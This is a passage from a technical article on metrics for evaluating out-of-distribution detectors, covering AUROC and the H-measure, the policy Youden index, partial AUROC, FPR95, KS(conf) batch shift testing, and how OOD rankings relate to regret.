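Someone still has to choose the distribution. Hand and Anagnostopoulos propose a beta distribution with parameters q + 1 and 2 − q as the default when OOD is the positive class. Anagnostopoulos and Hand use it in their R package, where users can also set their own. The default peaks at c = q, where k equals 1, so it gives the most weight to the cost ratio implied by the KS threshold. But the distribution is very broad. With 1% OOD inputs, it peaks where a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, yet about half of its weight is on ratios below 2.5. The default would therefore be a poor choice for a clinic where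 misses are much worse than false alarms.

In 2011, Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied with a different reading of the AUROC. Suppose that the user doesn't pick the best threshold for the costs but uses the score of a randomly chosen input, and that c is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The expected cost is then

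$$\tfrac{1}{4} - q(1-q)\left(\text{AUROC} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

which falls in a straight line as the AUROC rises. The rule for choosing thresholds and the distribution of costs are the same for every detector, so the incoherence disappears. According to *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015), defenders of the AUROC also reject Hand's cost distribution as an unnatural guess. That paper makes a separate complaint, that the H-measure's plot has no clear diagonal to represent chance.

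Both results are correct, but they make different assumptions about the user. Hand's user knows the costs and sets the threshold accordingly. The user in the reply sets it at random. Nobody running a detector would do this, but it is a fair description of not knowing the threshold yet. Baranovski makes a similar distinction between two uses of the AUROC, which is consistent as a measure of ranking but not as an average over cost ratios. Hand's objection therefore matters most to someone who takes a higher AUROC as evidence of lower costs. Someone who knows the costs can calculate C(t) directly and needs neither measure.

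### A decision rule that already exists

Sometimes the rule for acting on scores comes before the choice of detector. Baranovski's policy Youden index is meant for this case. Let π(s) be the probability that the user acts on an input with score s, where higher scores are at least as likely to lead to action. The index is the mean of π over OOD inputs minus its mean over ID inputs:

$$J_\pi = \text{mean}[\pi(s^{OOD})] - \text{mean}[\pi(s^{ID})]$$

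Suppose a clinic reviews every photograph that scores above 0.70 and a random half of the others that score above 0.45. With the fifteen scores, it would review 60% of the OOD inputs and 15% of the ID inputs on average, so the index is 0.45. This is the average of the J values at the two cut-offs, 0.6 and 0.3. If the clinic used only one cut-off, the index would be J at that cut-off.

When one type of error matters more than the other, Baranovski multiplies the ID mean by a cost ratio before subtracting it. Setting that ratio to k makes the index agree with expected cost.

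The policy has to mean the same thing for every detector, such as flagging any input that scores higher than 95% of ID inputs. The policy Youden index is then the TPR at a 5% FPR, minus 0.05. A fixed cut-off such as 0.45 would not work, because one detector's scores may run from 0 to 1 and another's from −50 to 10.

Baranovski also defines a weighted AUROC that counts only pairs the policy treats differently, but warns against ranking models by it. In one example, five applicants would repay a loan and five would default, and the lender approves everyone whose estimated chance of repaying is above 70%. With one model, the lender approves a single applicant, who repays. With another, it approves four, of whom three repay. The first model has the higher weighted AUROC, 1 against 0.86, because it separates only five pairs of a repayer and a defaulter and orders them all correctly. However, its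 policy Youden index is 0.2, compared with 0.4 for the second model, which leads to two more good loans and one bad one.

### Limits on false alarms or misses

Many users can't state a cost ratio but know how many false alarms they can handle. If a clinic can follow up 1% of its ordinary photographs, the relevant figure is the TPR at an FPR of 1%. With 1,000 ID test inputs, the threshold for that FPR depends on the ten or so highest ID scores, so the result is noisy.

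The partial AUROC is an alternative that covers a range of thresholds. It is the area under the ROC curve from an FPR of 0 up to a chosen limit α:

$$\text{pAUROC}(\alpha) = \int_0^{\alpha} \text{TPR}\; d(\text{FPR})$$

For the fifteen scores and an FPR limit of 0.2, the area is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.10. Dividing by 0.2 gives 0.5, the average TPR over that range. scikit-learn's `roc_auc_score` with `max_fpr=0.2` instead rescales the area so that a useless detector gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1, which gives 0.72 for these scores. A paper should state which version it reports.

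Choosing the limit takes judgement, and changing it can change which detector ranks higher if their ROC curves cross, as those of detectors A and B did. The researcher should set the limit before seeing the results, based on how many false alarms the users can handle.

If misses are the greater danger, FPR95 is a suitable measure when OOD is the positive class, because it gives the share of ID inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. Catching the last few per cent adds many false alarms. The normal detector with an AUROC of 0.95 flags 25% of ID inputs to catch 95% of OOD inputs, and 50% to catch 99%. A threshold that catches 95% of one OOD dataset may also catch less of another.

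| Situation | Measure | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has fixed a threshold yet | AUROC | Crossing ROC curves |
| One threshold, and k is close to 1 | D+ | Choose the threshold on separate data |
| Known costs and OOD frequency | Expected cost | Compare with flagging nothing and flagging everything |
| A small budget for false alarms | TPR at that FPR, or partial AUROC | Too few ID inputs to fix the threshold |
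| Nearly all OOD inputs must be caught | FPR95 with OOD as the positive class | Hard inputs missing from the test data |
| OOD inputs are rare and people check the flags | Precision, with the TPR | Use the expected OOD frequency, not the test's |
| The rule for acting on scores is fixed | Policy Youden index | The rule must mean the same for every detector |

### Whether a whole batch has shifted

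A misaligned lens affects every photograph a camera takes, so we can detect the problem by checking whether a batch of photographs differs from normal ones, without judging each photograph. The KS *test* is suited to this, even though its p-value is a poor way to rank detectors.

Sun and Lampert, in *KS(conf)*, whose preliminary version appeared in 2019, apply it to a classifier's confidence, usually its maximum softmax probability:

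1. Run the classifier on a reference set of normal images and estimate the distribution function F of its confidence values.
2. For each new batch of m images, replace every confidence value z by F(z). If nothing has changed, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1.
3. Find the largest gap, in either direction, between the batch's ECDF and the straight line from 0 to 1.
4. Raise an alarm if the gap exceeds a limit that depends on m and on the accepted rate of false alarms, α:

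$$\theta_\alpha \approx \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2m}}$$

For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the limit on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is 0.163 with 100 images and 0.051 with 1,000. A user can therefore detect smaller changes with a larger batch without causing more false alarms. With single images, a user can catch more OOD inputs only by accepting more false alarms.

Sun and Lampert tested five ImageNet classifiers on photographs of ten animal categories that were not in the training data. Judging single images by their confidence hardly worked, with AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.64. The total variation distance between the ID and OOD confidence values was below 0.2 for all five classifiers, so no rule based on one image's confidence could have had a J above 0.2. But KS(conf) detected the change practically every time in batches of 1,000 images, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Batches of 50 to 100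 images were enough for video frames, which were easier.

A simpler test that raises an alarm when the average confidence is too low did nearly as well as KS(conf) on the mixed animal photographs. But it never detected batches containing only bobcats, seals, sheep or blue whales. The classifiers were more confident about bobcats than about normal images. KS(conf) detected all of these batches because it uses the unsigned D. This is the right choice here, since a change in either direction is a reason to check the system. KS(conf) also detected when a frozen camera sent the same image repeatedly, usually within about 30 images. No single-image detector could do this with a frozen ID image, because each copy looks normal.

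These networks are old, and their reactions to damaged images would have been hard to predict. When 60% of the pixels were defective, KS(conf) needed 30 images to detect the change in the NASNetAlarge network. At 80%, it needed 1,000, because the network had become confident again, and the network labelled images of pure black-and-white noise "window screen".

A batch test is a poor substitute for a detector when OOD inputs are rare. If a share β of the batch is OOD, the true gap is β times D. With 1% OOD inputs, the gap is at most 0.01, even if the scores separate the two groups perfectly, and the alarm limit doesn't fall to 0.01 until the batch has about 26,500 images. Sun and Lampert also point out that a large enough batch reveals any difference, including ones that no operator cares about. An unusually large number of melanoma patients in one week could set off the alarm even if every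 photograph is ID.

Alibi Detect, a Python library from Seldon, includes a similar test. It runs a KS test on the entropies of a classifier's predictions and by default reports a shift when the p-value is below 0.05. At that threshold, a system that tests a new batch every hour would raise more than one false alarm a day on average. The library's documentation advises using reference data that the model was not trained on.

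Caron and colleagues prefer the Wasserstein distance for batches because it works with several features at once, whereas the KS statistic is hard to compute for more than one variable. They tested it on simulated data with 100 features, which they reduced to two. Half of the 100 test batches were shifted. Caron and colleagues scored each batch, rather than each input, by its distance from the reference data. The AUROC rose with the size of the shift for the Wasserstein distance and the other distances they tried, so the result supports batch testing in general more than it supports any one distance.

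### Finding errors instead of unfamiliar inputs

Some users only need to know when the classifier's answer is unreliable, whether or not the input is unfamiliar. A good result on OOD detection is weak evidence that a detector can identify unreliable answers.

The low correlations that Paplhám and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 come from a larger comparison of fourteen uncertainty methods on several kinds of image. They measured *regret*, the classifier's expected error above the unavoidable minimum. This requires knowing how ambiguous each image is, so they used datasets in which many people had labelled the same image. One of these datasets has about fifty labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. A method ranked higher on regret if the images it rated least uncertain had lower average regret.

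| Dataset | Correlation between the OOD and regret rankings |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.18 (near-OOD), 0.04 (far-OOD) |
| Specialised images such as plankton and trees (median of several datasets) | 0.21 |
| Faces labelled by apparent age | 0.64 (near-OOD), 0.47 (far-OOD) |

Random variation between training runs doesn't explain the low values on CIFAR-10. The regret rankings from two runs had a correlation of 0.93, and the near-OOD and far-OOD rankings had a correlation of 0.92. The choice of loss function matters somewhat. The CIFAR-10 figures use the logarithmic loss, and the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.53 with two other losses.

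A correlation of 0.18 from only fourteen methods is compatible with a true value as high as about 0.65. Paplhám and colleagues also used only one network architecture per dataset. Still, theory predicts this disagreement, because regret depends on what the classifier has learned about a particular input and the likelihood ratio does not. Switching from the AUROC to D+ wouldn't help, because both compare the scores of ID and OOD inputs.

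Few datasets have fifty labels per image, but selective prediction is a more practical test that needs only one. The system declines to answer on the inputs with the highest uncertainty, and the researcher measures the error on the rest. On CIFAR-10, this test ranked the methods almost exactly as regret did, with a correlation of 0.96. But the agreement depends on the data. The correlation was only 0.25 on one set of tree photographs, where the networks had learned from the full range of human labels. Most of the remaining error there came from images that people disagreed about.
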